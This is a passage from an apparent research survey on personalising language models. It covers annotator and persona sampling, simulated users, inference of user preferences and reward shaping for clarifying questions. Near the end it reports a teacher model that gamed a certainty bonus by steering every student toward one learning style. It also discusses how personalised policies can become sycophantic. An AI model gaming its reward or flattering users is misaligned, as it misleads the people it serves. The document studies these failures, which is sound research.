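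Returns are also harder to compare across latent users than across weights on the simplex. On the simplex, an arbitrary constant in one objective's reward adds an amount proportional to that objective's weight. A learned reward model can add a different constant for every combination of prompt and latent vector without changing any predicted choice, so the latent user with the lowest return may just have the lowest constant. Regret removes the constant, but only when it compares answers to the same prompt, scored for the same user. The check above could still work if developers generated answers for several users to each prompt and scored every answer for each of those users.

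Written personas have no natural coordinates for an adversary to adjust. If the adversary wrote its own personas, it could invent people with contradictory demands, and training would keep focusing on them because no answer satisfies them. For example, a persona that asks for a complete explanation in three words would have a low return under any policy.

One way to keep the problem bounded is to give the adversary a fixed list of annotators or personas and let it change only how often training samples each one. The possible sampling probabilities then form a simplex again, and someone has checked every user drawn. A minimum probability for each user would keep any from disappearing. This still requires a sound way to measure which users the policy serves badly. If the policy has to infer its user, changing the sampling frequencies also changes what it learns to assume when it has little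 evidence.

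## Sampling annotators, written personas and simulated users

The simplest source of users is a list of real people or of written descriptions of people. Training can only sample users from this list, so who is on it matters as much as the rule for drawing from it. Developers also have to decide which prompts to pair with each user, because a pensioner and a student ask different questions.

### Four sources of users

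*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 real people from 75 countries. They described themselves and how they think an AI model should behave, then talked to models from a pool of 21 and rated the answers. For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) invented 1,586 Americans. They sampled attributes from US Census Bureau survey records, removed the roughly 8.5% of combinations that GPT-4 found inconsistent, added personality traits from published statistics, and had GPT-4 write the rest of each persona.

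*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) represents each user as a set of weights over ten existing reward models, rather than as a written description. It draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, and a user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) generated 1,500 personas with the explicit aim of training a policy that works for real people.

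| Source | What a draw contains | How the population was built | Data | Test on real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | A person's ratings and survey answers | Census-matched samples of 300 in the UK and the US, regional quotas elsewhere | 68,371 rated answers | The users are real |
| PERSONA | A written profile | In proportion to the US population | 200 comparisons per persona | 80 people imitated 20 of the personas |
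| PersonalLLM | Ten weights | Random, in any number | 10,402 prompts with eight answers each | Comparison with US opinion surveys |
| FSPO | A few labelled comparisons, optionally with a persona | 30 personas for each combination of age, location and gender | Over a million comparisons across three tasks | 50 people judged the policy's answers |

The tests in the last column measure different things. In the PERSONA test, GPT-4 mostly agreed with people imitating the same persona, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.6 and 0.8. GPT-4 thus interprets a profile much as people do, but nobody who fits the profile took part. The PersonalLLM users scored 0.839 out of 1 for how closely their survey answers matched the distribution of American opinion, slightly better than the language models in the comparison. A population can match that distribution even if none of its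 members resembles a real person.

Singh and colleagues tested a trained policy on new people, who labelled some comparisons that the policy used to answer new questions. Participants preferred its answers to the base model's 68% of the time, while simulated users had preferred them 83% of the time. It's unclear how much of the participants' preference came from personalisation, because the human test didn't include a policy trained on pooled preferences. In simulation, such a policy beat the base model 72% of the time.

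Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *PRISM-X*, for which 530 PRISM participants returned two years later. The team had trained two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the PRISM ratings, one with a learned embedding for each person and one with everyone's preferences pooled. In blind conversations, participants rated the personalised policy 5.8 points above the original model on a 100-point scale and the pooled policy 4.3 points above it, so personalisation added only about 1.5 points.

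### Drawing users or drawing comparisons

Singh and colleagues' algorithm first draws a user, then a few of that user's comparisons as context, then further comparisons to train on. A simpler approach is to shuffle everybody's comparisons together and draw from the pile. This draws annotator $h$ with probability

$$\rho(h) = \frac{n_h}{\sum_k n_k},$$

where $n_h$ is the number of comparisons that $h$ labelled, so prolific annotators count for more.

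In the running example, suppose three type A annotators label 10 comparisons each and one type B annotator labels 90. Sampling annotators uniformly gives type A a 75% share, and a policy that isn't conditioned on the user gives the short answer 73% of the time. Sampling comparisons uniformly cuts type A's share to 25%, because the type B annotator labeled 90 of the 120 comparisons, and the short answer falls to 27%.

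The imbalance in real data depends on how people took part and how developers count comparisons. PRISM participants usually rated four answers at the start of a conversation and two at each later turn. *SynthesizeMe!* turns every possible pair of answers into a comparison, so the opening turn yields six and each later turn yields one. Before any filtering, a participant with six two-turn conversations would contribute 42 comparisons, and one with six ten-turn conversations would contribute 90. The six comparisons from an opening turn come from only four ratings, so they carry less information than six separate judgements. In the paper's filtered data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, the median user has 7 comparisons but the average is about 10, because a few users contribute many.

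PERSONA avoids the problem by giving each persona the same number of comparisons. When the data is uneven, drawing users equally means that training repeats the comparisons of annotators who gave only a few, and may overfit to them. A compromise is to draw annotators in proportion to the square root of $n_h$, which in the example gives each type exactly half of the draws.

### Shares for each group

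Developers can also set each group's share of the sample. PERSONA allocates profiles in proportion to the US population, so a group that makes up 1% of the population gets about 16 profiles. FSPO gives every combination of traits 30 personas, or 2% of the total, however rare that combination is. PRISM mixes the two approaches, and its large British and American samples tilt the dataset towards those countries.

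These shares matter most when everyone gets the same policy. Kirk and colleagues measured their effect in a simplified case by letting different panels of PRISM participants choose one of the 21 models for everybody, then checking how much other participants liked the choice. Small panels were more likely to choose badly, and panels of men tended to leave other participants worse off. Compared with representative panels of 100, panels of 100 white Americans chose models that had higher average ratings across the whole population but left non-white participants worse off. No model was the favourite more than 45% of the time, so any single choice left most people preferring another model.

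Developers can correct the proportions of a persona pool after generating it. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) resampled a pool to match the distribution of psychological traits in real populations, which cut the mismatch by 45% to 50% with two language models. Random sampling from the same pool made almost no difference, so the gain came from the new proportions. But a developer first has to name the target population. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 persona studies and found that 43% aimed at an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35% explicitly discussed representativeness.

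### Matching prompts to people

Castricato and colleagues draw the persona and the prompt independently. They argue that if each topic came mainly from the group most interested in it, a model could learn to associate the topic with that group and adopt the group's opinions without learning anything about the individual.

Pairing users and questions independently also gives some users questions they would never send. Suppose half of all users are students and half are pensioners. Half of everyone's questions are about what to cook for dinner, and students ask the rest about first-year exams while pensioners ask about pension payments. Independent pairing would assign some of the exam questions to pensioners and some of the pension questions to students.

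| Persona and question | Share when matched | Share when independent |
|---|---|---|
| Student, dinner | 25% | 25% |
| Student, exams | 25% | 12.5% |
| Student, pension payments | 0% | 12.5% |
| Pensioner, dinner | 25% | 25% |
| Pensioner, exams | 0% | 12.5% |
| Pensioner, pension payments | 25% | 12.5% |

A quarter of the independently drawn pairs of user and question are mismatched, such as a pensioner asking how to revise for first-year exams. With ten equally common kinds of user, each with its own questions, 45% would be mismatched. The reward model's scores for these pairs are guesses about what such a user would want, and the policy trains on them.

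Pairing also changes what a policy can learn about the user from the prompt alone. A hidden-user policy maximises average reward over $\rho(u\mid x)$, the distribution of users who send prompt $x$. With matched pairs, the policy can answer the exam question for a student. If pairs are independent, $\rho(u\mid x)$ equals $\rho(u)$, so the policy can't use the question to infer whether the user is a student or a pensioner. Kirk and colleagues suggest that information about users in the prompts helped the pooled policy in PRISM-X, where people may have returned to topics they had discussed two years earlier.

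Real conversations fall between the two extremes. After accounting for the kind of conversation participants chose, 11% of the associations between identity and topic in the PRISM dataset were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. Older participants, for example, asked more about travel and elections. But in 84% of small clusters of similar prompts, the senders were at least as demographically varied as a random sample.

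Singh and colleagues offer a practical compromise by asking a language model for both "global" questions that anyone might send and "specific" questions tied to a trait, such as retirement for older people. In the example, this would keep the dinner question for everybody and remove the impossible pairs. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) match questions to personas more closely in *PersonaFeedback*. They found that generating questions from a complete profile tends to produce stereotypes, so they instead use a few traits inferred from sampled reading material. Human annotators then discard unnatural questions. Zhang and colleagues don't need to match questions to users because they draw users and queries as pairs from existing data.

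Independent pairing does less harm in PERSONA than in the example because almost anyone could have an opinion on PERSONA's prompts. Castricato and colleagues took the prompts from PRISM and kept the controversial ones.

### Reinforcement learning with sampled personas

Some 2026 work trains the policy in conversation with simulated users. *PB-GRPO* (2026) uses persona-driven simulation to train socially adaptive agents. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) draws persona instructions uniformly at random and keeps them fixed for a whole group of attempts, which avoids the distortion from mixing users within a group. Under uniform sampling, an impatient persona is as common in training as any other, regardless of how common impatient people are among real users.

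Adding personas doesn't guarantee a better policy. *PersonaForge* (2026) builds its training data with a method called Reverse Deep Construction, but in one control experiment it used profiles sampled in the forward direction instead. With the same amount of data and quality checks, the overall score of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model rose by a statistically insignificant 1.2%, while its score for appropriate tool use fell by 5.8%.

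### How varied the users need to be

The mix of users also affects how quickly a system can learn a reward model from their choices. Kang studies this for rewards of the form

$$r(x,y,u) = \lambda_u^\top \phi(x,y),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of features that all users share and $\lambda_u$ holds user $u$'s weights on them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses rewards of this kind, and on simulated users it needed only five comparisons from a new person to beat a standard reward model. The PersonalLLM users fit the form exactly, with the ten reward models as features. In Kang's setting the system has to learn both the features and the weights.

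In each round, the system samples a user from $\rho$, and the current policy writes answers to a prompt. The user picks one, and the system refits its reward model to all the choices so far. Regret here is the reward lost when the system ranks the wrong answer first. Kang proves that if the users are diverse enough, the total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If they aren't, the worst-case total for any learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

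To see what "diverse enough" means, suppose the system has the users' weights almost right but its features are wrong by $g(x,y)$. The users' choices can reveal the error only if it changes somebody's reward. The average squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[g(x,y)^\top G\, g(x,y)\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\rho}\big[\lambda_u\lambda_u^\top\big].$$

Kang's condition requires this quantity to stay above zero for every error that would change the top-ranked answer and make users meaningfully worse off. A simple sufficient condition is that the second-moment matrix $G$ has full rank, which means that the users' weights together span the feature space.

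Suppose the features are brevity and humour. Type A users have weights (1, 0) and type B users have weights (0, 1). $G$ is diagonal in each case below, and the last column gives the signal from an error of size $\delta$ in the humour feature.

| Users | Diagonal of $G$ | Signal about humour |
|---|---|---|
| All type A | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.5, 0.5 | $0.5\,\delta^2$ |
| 99% A, 1% B | 0.99, 0.01 | $0.01\,\delta^2$ |

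The 50/50 and 99/1 splits both have full rank, so total regret is bounded. But the 99/1 split provides only a fiftieth as much signal about humour as the 50/50 split, and its limit on regret can be much higher.

Full rank is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose all the users are identical and don't care about humour. An error in the humour feature never changes the best answer for them, so it does them no harm. The same error could badly affect a new user who does care about humour, but the theorem covers only a fixed, finite set of users, all of whom can be sampled from $\rho$.

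The theorem also assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to longer lists, and that the true reward belongs to a bounded, continuous family that the system can fit exactly. Every user's best answer must beat all the alternatives by some minimum margin, which excludes users who are nearly indifferent.

It is less certain that diversity is *necessary*. Kang also proves, without assuming diversity, that when learning from a fixed dataset, the number of samples needed for regret $\varepsilon$ grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The proof derives a detectable difference between good and bad reward models from its other assumptions, so those assumptions may already rule out the cases in which diversity would fail. The online simulation used a single set of ten diverse users, so it doesn't show whether diversity is necessary.

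All of this concerns learning the reward from people's choices. Once the reward model is frozen, sampling a rare user more often trains the policy more on that user but adds no information about what the user wants.

Sampling many users does not guarantee variety. *PAFO* (2026) reuses the PersonalLLM design with 100 users and a Dirichlet concentration of 0.001. At that concentration, about 96% of users put more than 99% of their weight on a single reward model, so the 100 users amount to roughly ten kinds. These are enough to span all ten directions, but they give a policy almost no training on users who balance several priorities. Zollo and colleagues saw tight clusters even at 0.01 and used 0.05 for their personalisation experiments.

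### How closely simulated users resemble people

Written personas often differ less in their preferences than their descriptions suggest. Zollo and colleagues had a reward model choose among eight answers on behalf of 500 personas. A majority of the personas shared the same choice on close to 90% of prompts, while a majority of 1,000 of their weighted users did so on about half. This uniformity may reflect the reward model more than the personas, since a model that made little use of written profiles would produce the same result.

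PRISM-X tests this more directly because each simulated user had a real counterpart. GPT-4o played every participant, using that person's demographics and self-description. In one condition it ranked the participant's four real conversations, and in the other it held its own conversations before ranking. The human column compares each participant's ranking with the same person's ratings.

| Measure | Humans | GPT-4o, participant's conversations | GPT-4o, own conversations |
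|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the participant's favourite of four (chance: 25%) | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Agreement with the participant's ranking (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Ranked the first-placed model best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Ranked the last-placed model best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

The simulated users recovered the average popularity of the four models, with correlations of at least 0.98, which may be good enough for choosing between finished models. But training a user-conditioned policy depends on the differences between individuals, and the simulation mostly missed these. GPT-4o's choices were also strongly affected by the order in which it saw the models, which has nothing to do with anyone's preferences.

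The simulated users' conversations also varied much less from person to person than those of real users, especially on emotional wellbeing. Simulated users favoured general policy topics such as universal basic income, while some subjects, including abortion and immigration to the UK, came up only among real people. They also flattered the assistant more and often repeated phrases from their own profiles. In a separate test on retail customer service, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) scored how closely simulators matched human behaviour. An ordinary simulator scored 35% and one with persona prompts scored 37%, compared with 88% for humans.

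Simulated users can also be inconsistent, and fixing this can make them too predictable. *Synthia* (2025) found that personas from an earlier method often contradicted themselves, and did better by basing personas on real social media posts. Singh and colleagues found that many of their first profiles left preferences open, so the same persona might want vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. When a profile didn't settle a comparison, they had GPT-4o pick an answer at random and add a detail to the profile to justify it. The average entropy of repeated choices fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. For a choice between two answers, that is like going from picking the same one 66% of the time to 97%.

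Real people are probably less consistent than personas. PRISM-X participants' ratings and rankings gave the same favourite only 69% of the time, though they had the harder task of choosing among four conversations. A policy trained on very consistent personas may infer too much from a real person's first few choices.

Better simulators may close some of these gaps. GPT-4o was an old model by the time PRISM-X appeared, and Kirk and colleagues describe their profile prompts as a widely used but relatively naive method. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) trains a model to write user descriptions by comparing what simulated and real users do, and reports that its simulations preserve more of real users' diversity.

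### Why developers still use simulated users

The usual argument for simulation is cost. Zollo and colleagues consider it impractical to collect human feedback throughout the development of a method. To avoid collecting human preferences on a large scale, *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) used simulated readers to train a system that adapts fact-checking explanations. One-off human datasets aren't always that expensive, though. PRISM's 1,500 participants cost about £16,000 in pay, at £9 an hour for 70 minutes each. But new answers and new kinds of user need new ratings, which a language model can supply at any time.

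Simulation can also include people whom crowdwork platforms rarely reach. PRISM, for example, has only English speakers, and its participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated. But the text that language models learn from also over-represents some groups, as Castricato and colleagues point out, so the personas added to fill a gap may be the least accurate.

The privacy argument for fictional personas is stronger, because they have no conversations to leak. PRISM replaces names with codes but links conversations on sensitive subjects to detailed personal profiles, and it acknowledges that risks remain. PRISM-X participants also found personalisation based on explicit judgements much more acceptable (74 out of 100) than systems that infer preferences from things like chat histories (53).

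Developers who collect real preferences may be able to use them for years. In 2023, PRISM participants wrote about how an AI model should behave. When they saw their answers again two years later, 92% agreed that the answers still described what they wanted.

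## How a policy learns to act on an inferred user

A deployed policy rarely has a complete description of its user, so it has to infer what the person wants from past choices, earlier conversations or the current message. How this information reaches the policy determines what developers have to train and what a new user has to supply.

### Routes into the policy

| What the policy receives | What developers train | What a new user supplies |
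|---|---|---|
| A latent vector appended to the input | An encoder and a reward model, then the policy | A few labelled comparisons |
| A learned embedding for each known user | The embeddings and the policy together | Nothing for the generic embedding; labelled comparisons and more training for a personal one |
| A written summary of the user | A summariser and a model that reads the summaries | Past conversations or choices |
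| Preference weights in the prompt | The policy | The weights |
| The raw history | The policy | The history, which the policy rereads at every request |

The second route is P-RLHF, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. Each known user gets a short block of learned vectors, which the system places in front of the prompt. In the simplest version, user $i$'s embedding is $e_i = e_0 + o_i$, where $e_0$ is a generic embedding shared by everyone and $o_i$ is a personal offset. A stranger gets $e_0$ alone. To make $e_0$ useful, training applies the DPO loss $\ell$ twice to every comparison, once with the annotator's identity and once without it:

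$$\alpha\,\ell\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,u_i)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,u_0)\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

In one test, seven of ten simulated annotators always preferred the longer of two summaries and three always preferred the shorter. The trained policy wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. Li and colleagues count the empty summaries as a success, because the reward for a user who always prefers the shorter summary keeps rising as summaries shrink. But no real reader wants an empty summary, so the result also shows how badly a policy can extrapolate from choices. With the generic embedding, the policy wrote long summaries, much as ordinary DPO did, because it had learned to assume that unknown users share the preference of the majority in the training data.

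On PRISM, GPT-4o played the users and chose P-RLHF's answers over those of an ordinary DPO policy 62% to 66% of the time. Both policies also received the users' self-descriptions, so the learned embeddings seem to have helped. But the test covers only 76 samples from 20 users, and it counts a tie as a win for both sides, which inflates the figures.

Written summaries can generalise to users not seen in training. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan et al., 2025) trains a summariser and a reward model together, a method called PLUS. The summariser writes a short description of a user from their history, and the reward model uses it to predict which of two answers the user chose. PPO trains the summariser, using the log-probability that the reward model assigns to the user's actual choice as the reward. Training alternates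 between the two models, so the reward model learns to use the summaries as the summariser learns to make them more useful for prediction.

The joint training matters more than the summariser's general ability. On the two-user version of UltraFeedback-P, PLUS predicted 69.4% of choices with a reward model of half a billion parameters. A reward model six times as large, trained on summaries from GPT-4o, predicted 59.3%. The small reward model predicted 59.6% when given the raw history instead of summaries. Raw history also transferred less well to new subjects. After training on users who liked cats or dogs, accuracy on users who liked birds or rabbits was 72.5% with raw history and 93.7% with PLUS.

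Nam and colleagues put PLUS's user summaries into GPT-4o's prompt instead of training a policy to answer users. With the summaries, GPT-4o's answers beat its default ones 72% to 28% on prompts for 308 PRISM participants outside the training set. The judge was a reward model conditioned on participants' stated preferences. PLUS's own reward model predicted unseen participants' actual choices poorly, so the 72% may overstate how well the summaries capture people's preferences.

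*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) connects the summary directly to the policy. It uses GRPO to reward a summary when it helps a language model assign a higher relative probability to the answer the user chose, and can then fine-tune that model on the summaries. The loss averages over each user's comparisons before averaging over users, so users with more comparisons don't count for more. The summaries work with other models that developers can't retrain, and they shorten the context by up to a factor of ten. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (LinkedIn, 2026) found that similar summaries raised click-through rates in replayed logs, even for users who had stated no preferences.

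If users can supply preference weights in the prompt, the policy doesn't have to infer their preferences. But few people could say whether they want 70% or 80% helpfulness, so in practice a system would often have to infer the weights.

### The training distribution becomes a prior

If the reward model is given the user $u$ but the policy is given only some evidence $e$, such as an earlier message, the policy must give the same distribution of answers to every user who could have produced $e$. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu et al., 2025) describes this as a problem with a hidden state. The policy starts with a belief about the user, updates it after each reply and maximises the reward averaged over that belief.

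If training draws users independently of prompts, the belief that maximises the training objective is

$$b(u\mid e) = \frac{\rho(u)\,p(e\mid u)}{\sum_{u'}\rho(u')\,p(e\mid u')},$$

where $p(e\mid u)$ is the probability that user $u$ produces the evidence. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,e) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac1\tau\sum_u b(u\mid e)\,r(x,y,u)\Big).$$

The training user distribution $\rho$ is the prior in Bayes' rule for inferring the user. More capacity or longer training doesn't remove the prior's influence, because the policy still lacks information about the user.

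In the running example, suppose a phrase in the user's message is twice as likely to come from type B as from type A. If the policy was trained on 75% type A and 25% type B, the phrase raises the odds of type B from 1:3 to 2:3, a probability of 0.40, and the policy gives the short answer 60% of the time. If it was trained on equal shares, the same phrase raises the probability of type B to 0.67, and the policy gives the long answer 66% of the time.

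With enough evidence, the two policies converge. A type B user picks the long answer about 73% of the time and a type A user about 27%, so each long answer picked multiplies the odds that the user is type B by 2.72. The table is for a user who picked the long answer every time.

| Long answers picked | Probability of type B, trained on 75/25 | Probability of type B, trained on 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
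| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The choice of $\rho$ therefore matters most for new users. To see how much harm a wrong prior does, suppose there is no penalty, so the policy always gives the answer that the more likely type wants. Suppose also that each user provides one clue, which points to the right type two-thirds of the time.

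| Training users | Type A gets the right answer | Type B gets the right answer | Average when 75% of real users are type A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% A, 25% B | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The policy with the accurate prior ignores the clue, because 2-to-1 evidence for type B can't outweigh prior odds of 3 to 1 against it. Equal sampling serves type B far better, but only by making the policy overestimate how common type B is. Worst-case sampling over preference weights has the same side effect when the policy has to infer the weights instead of being given them.

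Developers can sample rare users more often without changing the prior if they multiply each user's whole contribution to the objective, both reward and penalty, by the user's deployment share divided by the training share. Under equal sampling, that means a weight of 1.5 for type A and 0.5 for type B. If the algorithm normalises rewards, as GRPO does, they have to apply the weights after normalisation, which may otherwise cancel them. Corrections like this require an estimate of the deployment population, and very large weights make training noisy.

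### When a question is worth asking

A policy can also ask the user a question. If it assigns probability $b = 0.75$ to type A and has to answer now, its best guess gets an average reward of 0.75. Knowing the type would raise that to 1. A question that reveals the type is therefore worth up to 0.25 of reward, or $1-\max(b,1-b)$ in general, before counting the user's time. The penalty on departing from the reference policy lowers this value, because the policy can't act fully on what it learns. With $\tau = 0.5$, the gain in the objective is about 0.16.

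A question has no immediate value if no answer to it would change what the policy does. At 0.75, a question whose reply is right two-thirds of the time is worth nothing by itself, for the same reason that the policy ignored the clue. Two such questions can be valuable together, because two independent replies pointing to type B favor it by 4 to 1, which is enough to change the policy's answer. A policy that values each question separately would never ask the first one.

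The prior also affects whether the policy asks a question. When a policy is trained on equal shares of each user type, a question that fully reveals the user's type raises expected reward by 0.50. If asking lowers reward by 0.3, that policy asks, even though the answer raises reward by only 0.25 on average in a population that is 75% type A.

Poddar and colleagues choose comparisons by how much the answers reveal about the latent vector $z$. After training the encoder, their algorithm samples batches of two to eight comparisons from the data. It runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each batch, from 4 patterns for two comparisons to 256 for eight, and keeps the batch whose answers carry the most information about $z$. Every new user then labels that same batch.

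In the control tasks, the policy performed as well with about two chosen comparisons as with about eight random ones. The main text reports a smaller reduction, with half as many questions needed for the same performance. Random questions are less efficient because some of them compare pairs that everybody agrees on. But the calculation used to choose questions assumes that all patterns of answers are equally likely, so a question that singles out one user in a hundred can score as highly as one that splits users in half. It also measures information about $z$ rather than reward, so it can select a question whose answer wouldn't change the policy's behaviour.

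Answers can also be wrong. Poddar's team found that the personalised reward model kept its advantage with a quarter of the labels flipped, and that it coped better with such noise when it had more labels. Bayes' rule predicts this improvement. If two types of user are equally common and always choose differently, and a quarter of the labels are wrong, a majority vote (breaking ties at random) identifies a user's type 75% of the time with two labels and 93% of the time with eight.

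The flipped-label test measures how accurately the reward model predicts choices, not how a policy behaves. With half the labels flipped, the user-conditioned model can match the pooled model's accuracy even if its encoder hasn't recognised its uncertainty. When two types of user disagree about every pair, a model that confidently picks a type at random is right half the time, and so is a model that stays undecided. But a policy acting on the first model would give half its users the opposite of what they want, while a policy acting on the second would hedge.

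### Rewarding a policy for learning about its user

If training scores each answer separately, a clarifying question looks like a poor answer. Training on whole conversations fixes this in principle, but the benefit of a good question arrives only at the end, so learning is slow. Wan and colleagues add a bonus at every turn for learning about the user:

$$r_t = R_t + \gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t).$$

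Here $R_t$ is the ordinary reward, $\gamma$ discounts later turns, and $\phi$ measures the quality of the current belief, for example the probability it gives to the user's true type.

A teacher model was trained in simulated lessons. For each training example, the simulator randomly gave a student model one of two learning styles, which the teacher didn't see. After every turn, a separate frozen model with seven billion parameters estimated the student's style from the conversation, and the teacher received a bonus if the estimate had improved. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the resulting lessons with those of a teacher trained without a bonus.

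| Bonus at each turn | Wins on personalisation | Wins on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the probability of the true style | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Increase in the logarithm of that probability | 74% | 57.5% |
| The probability itself, minus chance | 63% | 40.5% |

With the first bonus, the teacher learned to ask about the student's style in its opening turn. The logarithmic bonus gave almost the same personalisation without reducing quality. A bonus for the probability itself, rather than its increase, rewarded every extra turn after the teacher had identified the style, and the lessons grew longer.

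Wan's team justifies the first two bonuses with a theorem that adding differences of this kind doesn't change the best policy. In a conversation that ends, the theorem holds only if the final value of $\phi$ is treated as zero. With $\gamma = 1$, the bonuses add up to $\phi(b_T)-\phi(b_0)$, so a teacher that finishes with a better estimate gets more total reward. That probably helped in this experiment, because the ordinary reward model scored lessons without regard to the student's style and so alone gave the teacher no reason to adapt.

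When the teacher got a bonus for certainty about a student's style, regardless of the true style, it raised its certainty by steering everyone towards one style. It kept proposing hands-on activities to a student who had asked for stories. Using the true style in training prevents this, and it is easy to do in a simulator, which assigns each student's style. With real people, developers would need some other ground truth, such as choices that the policy hasn't seen.

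Inferring a student's style is an easy test because there are only two styles and students can name theirs when asked. Wan's team also built an exercise-advice task in which users have 20 attributes, five of which determine the right advice. Identifying these users takes several well-chosen questions.

### Preferences that change or surface late

Most of these methods assume that a user's preferences stay fixed, which lets a system write one summary and reuse it. Chen's team considers this assumption reasonable over the period that matters in many applications. If preferences change, old evidence should count for less. For example, suppose a policy assigns a user a 0.98 probability of being type B after five picks of the long answer. If users have a 10% chance of switching type between sessions, that probability should fall to 0.88 by the next session. A policy trained only on users with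 fixed preferences never learns to make this correction. To teach it, developers have to sample whole sequences of preferences instead of one user context per conversation.

In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) test an agent in simulated control tasks, including queue management and a maze, where events change the weights on several objectives. The agent never sees these weights, so it maintains a probability distribution over them, updates that distribution from recent results and conditions its policy on it. After a change, it outperformed agents with fixed weights. *PREFER* (2026) learns a user's weights on different aspects of product reviews while showing the user summaries. Its analysis measures how far the user's true weights move over time, which is zero if they never change. The method keeps every estimated weight slightly above zero, though a true weight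 may be zero.

A stable preference can also become relevant only in the middle of a task. *Pulse* (Zhuang, Liang and Ren, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has a user's need for wake-up calls stored in memory but is about to book a hotel without checking for them. A second model monitors the agent and can stay silent, add a fact from memory or stop an action before it happens. GRPO training gives this model a reward of 1 for the correct choice, −1 for an incorrect interruption and 0 for any other mistake. If the only options were silence and interruption, the penalty would raise the confidence needed to interrupt from one-half to two-thirds. The share of genuine conflicts in the training examples also sets the model's prior probability of a conflict. *Pulse* had the best results among the methods compared on two tests of personalised agents, scoring 71.9% on π-Bench and 46.4% on MCP-Persona.

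### Training on true contexts, deploying on guesses

Simulation makes it easy to give the policy the true user context during training. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, give their agent a user profile with each query. Training this way makes the policy insensitive to $\rho$ in the ideal case, but the policy also learns to treat the context as always correct. If deployment replaces the true type with the two-thirds-accurate clue from the earlier example, the policy follows every clue and gives the right answer 67% of the time, compared with 75% for a policy that ignores the clue.

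The same problem affects latent vectors. If the reward model and the policy receive the same $z$, the policy acts as confidently on a vector inferred from two comparisons as on one inferred from eight. This is true whether training draws $z$ from the prior or from annotators' posteriors. Developers can teach the policy caution by giving the reward model a vector inferred from an annotator's full history and the policy a vector inferred from only part of it, along with the variance or the length of the partial history. The reward then still reflects what the annotator wants, while the policy learns how much to rely on a short history. If developers shortened or corrupted the context for both models, the policy would learn to satisfy the preferences inferred from that context instead of the annotator's own.

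Existing methods already train on some incomplete information about users. P-RLHF includes a loss computed without the user's identity, which teaches the policy to respond when the user is unknown. Poddar et al. made four or eight copies of each labelled comparison and paired each copy with a different sample of the annotator's other choices. They found this essential for training the encoder on larger datasets. They were training a reward model, but the same approach would work for a policy.

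The share of empty contexts in training mainly affects how quickly a policy learns to handle them, because an empty context is detectable. Wrong labels look the same as correct ones, so the error rate in training determines how much weight the policy gives each label. Suppose two types of user always choose differently and 75% of users are type A. If 10% of training labels are wrong, one label pointing to type B raises the probability of type B from 0.25 to 0.75. If real users get 25% of labels wrong, that probability should be 0.50.

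There is also a way to add uncertainty after training. The ideal policy for a known user multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\tau)$, so the ideal policy for an uncertain user is a weighted geometric average of the policies for known users:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,e) \propto \prod_u \pi^*(y\mid x,u)^{\,b(u\mid e)}.$$

In the running example, the policy for type A gives the short answer 88% of the time and the policy for type B gives it 12% of the time. If the probability of type B is 0.40, combining the two policies with the formula produces the short answer 60% of the time, the same rate as a policy trained directly on the evidence. A developer could therefore train with equal sampling on true contexts and set the prior at deployment. This requires running the model once for each plausible type. For long answers, averaging the probabilities one token at a time only approximates the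 formula.

### Flattery and stereotypes

Inferring the user more accurately can make a policy more sycophantic. If somebody consistently picks answers that agree with them, a user-conditioned reward model learns to score agreement highly for that person, and a policy that identifies them correctly will agree more. Poddar's team acknowledges that a personalised model could become sycophantic or adapt to a malicious user. It suggests letting developers name topics on which the model doesn't personalise, and using the distribution over users to detect rare behaviour or answers about which users disagree. The experiments don't test either proposal. Rare behaviour is also a poor sign of malice, since many harmless users have unusual preferences. Zhang's team scores general task quality separately from personal preference, which gives the policy some incentive to stay accurate when the user would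 prefer agreement, though how much depends on the weights of the two scores.

Stereotyping comes from the prior. If 60% of pensioners in the training data are type B, a policy given only the information that someone is a pensioner will favour the long answer, even though 40% of pensioners want the short one. Evidence about the individual can correct this quickly. If a pensioner picks the short answer once, the probability that they are type B falls from 0.60 to 0.36.

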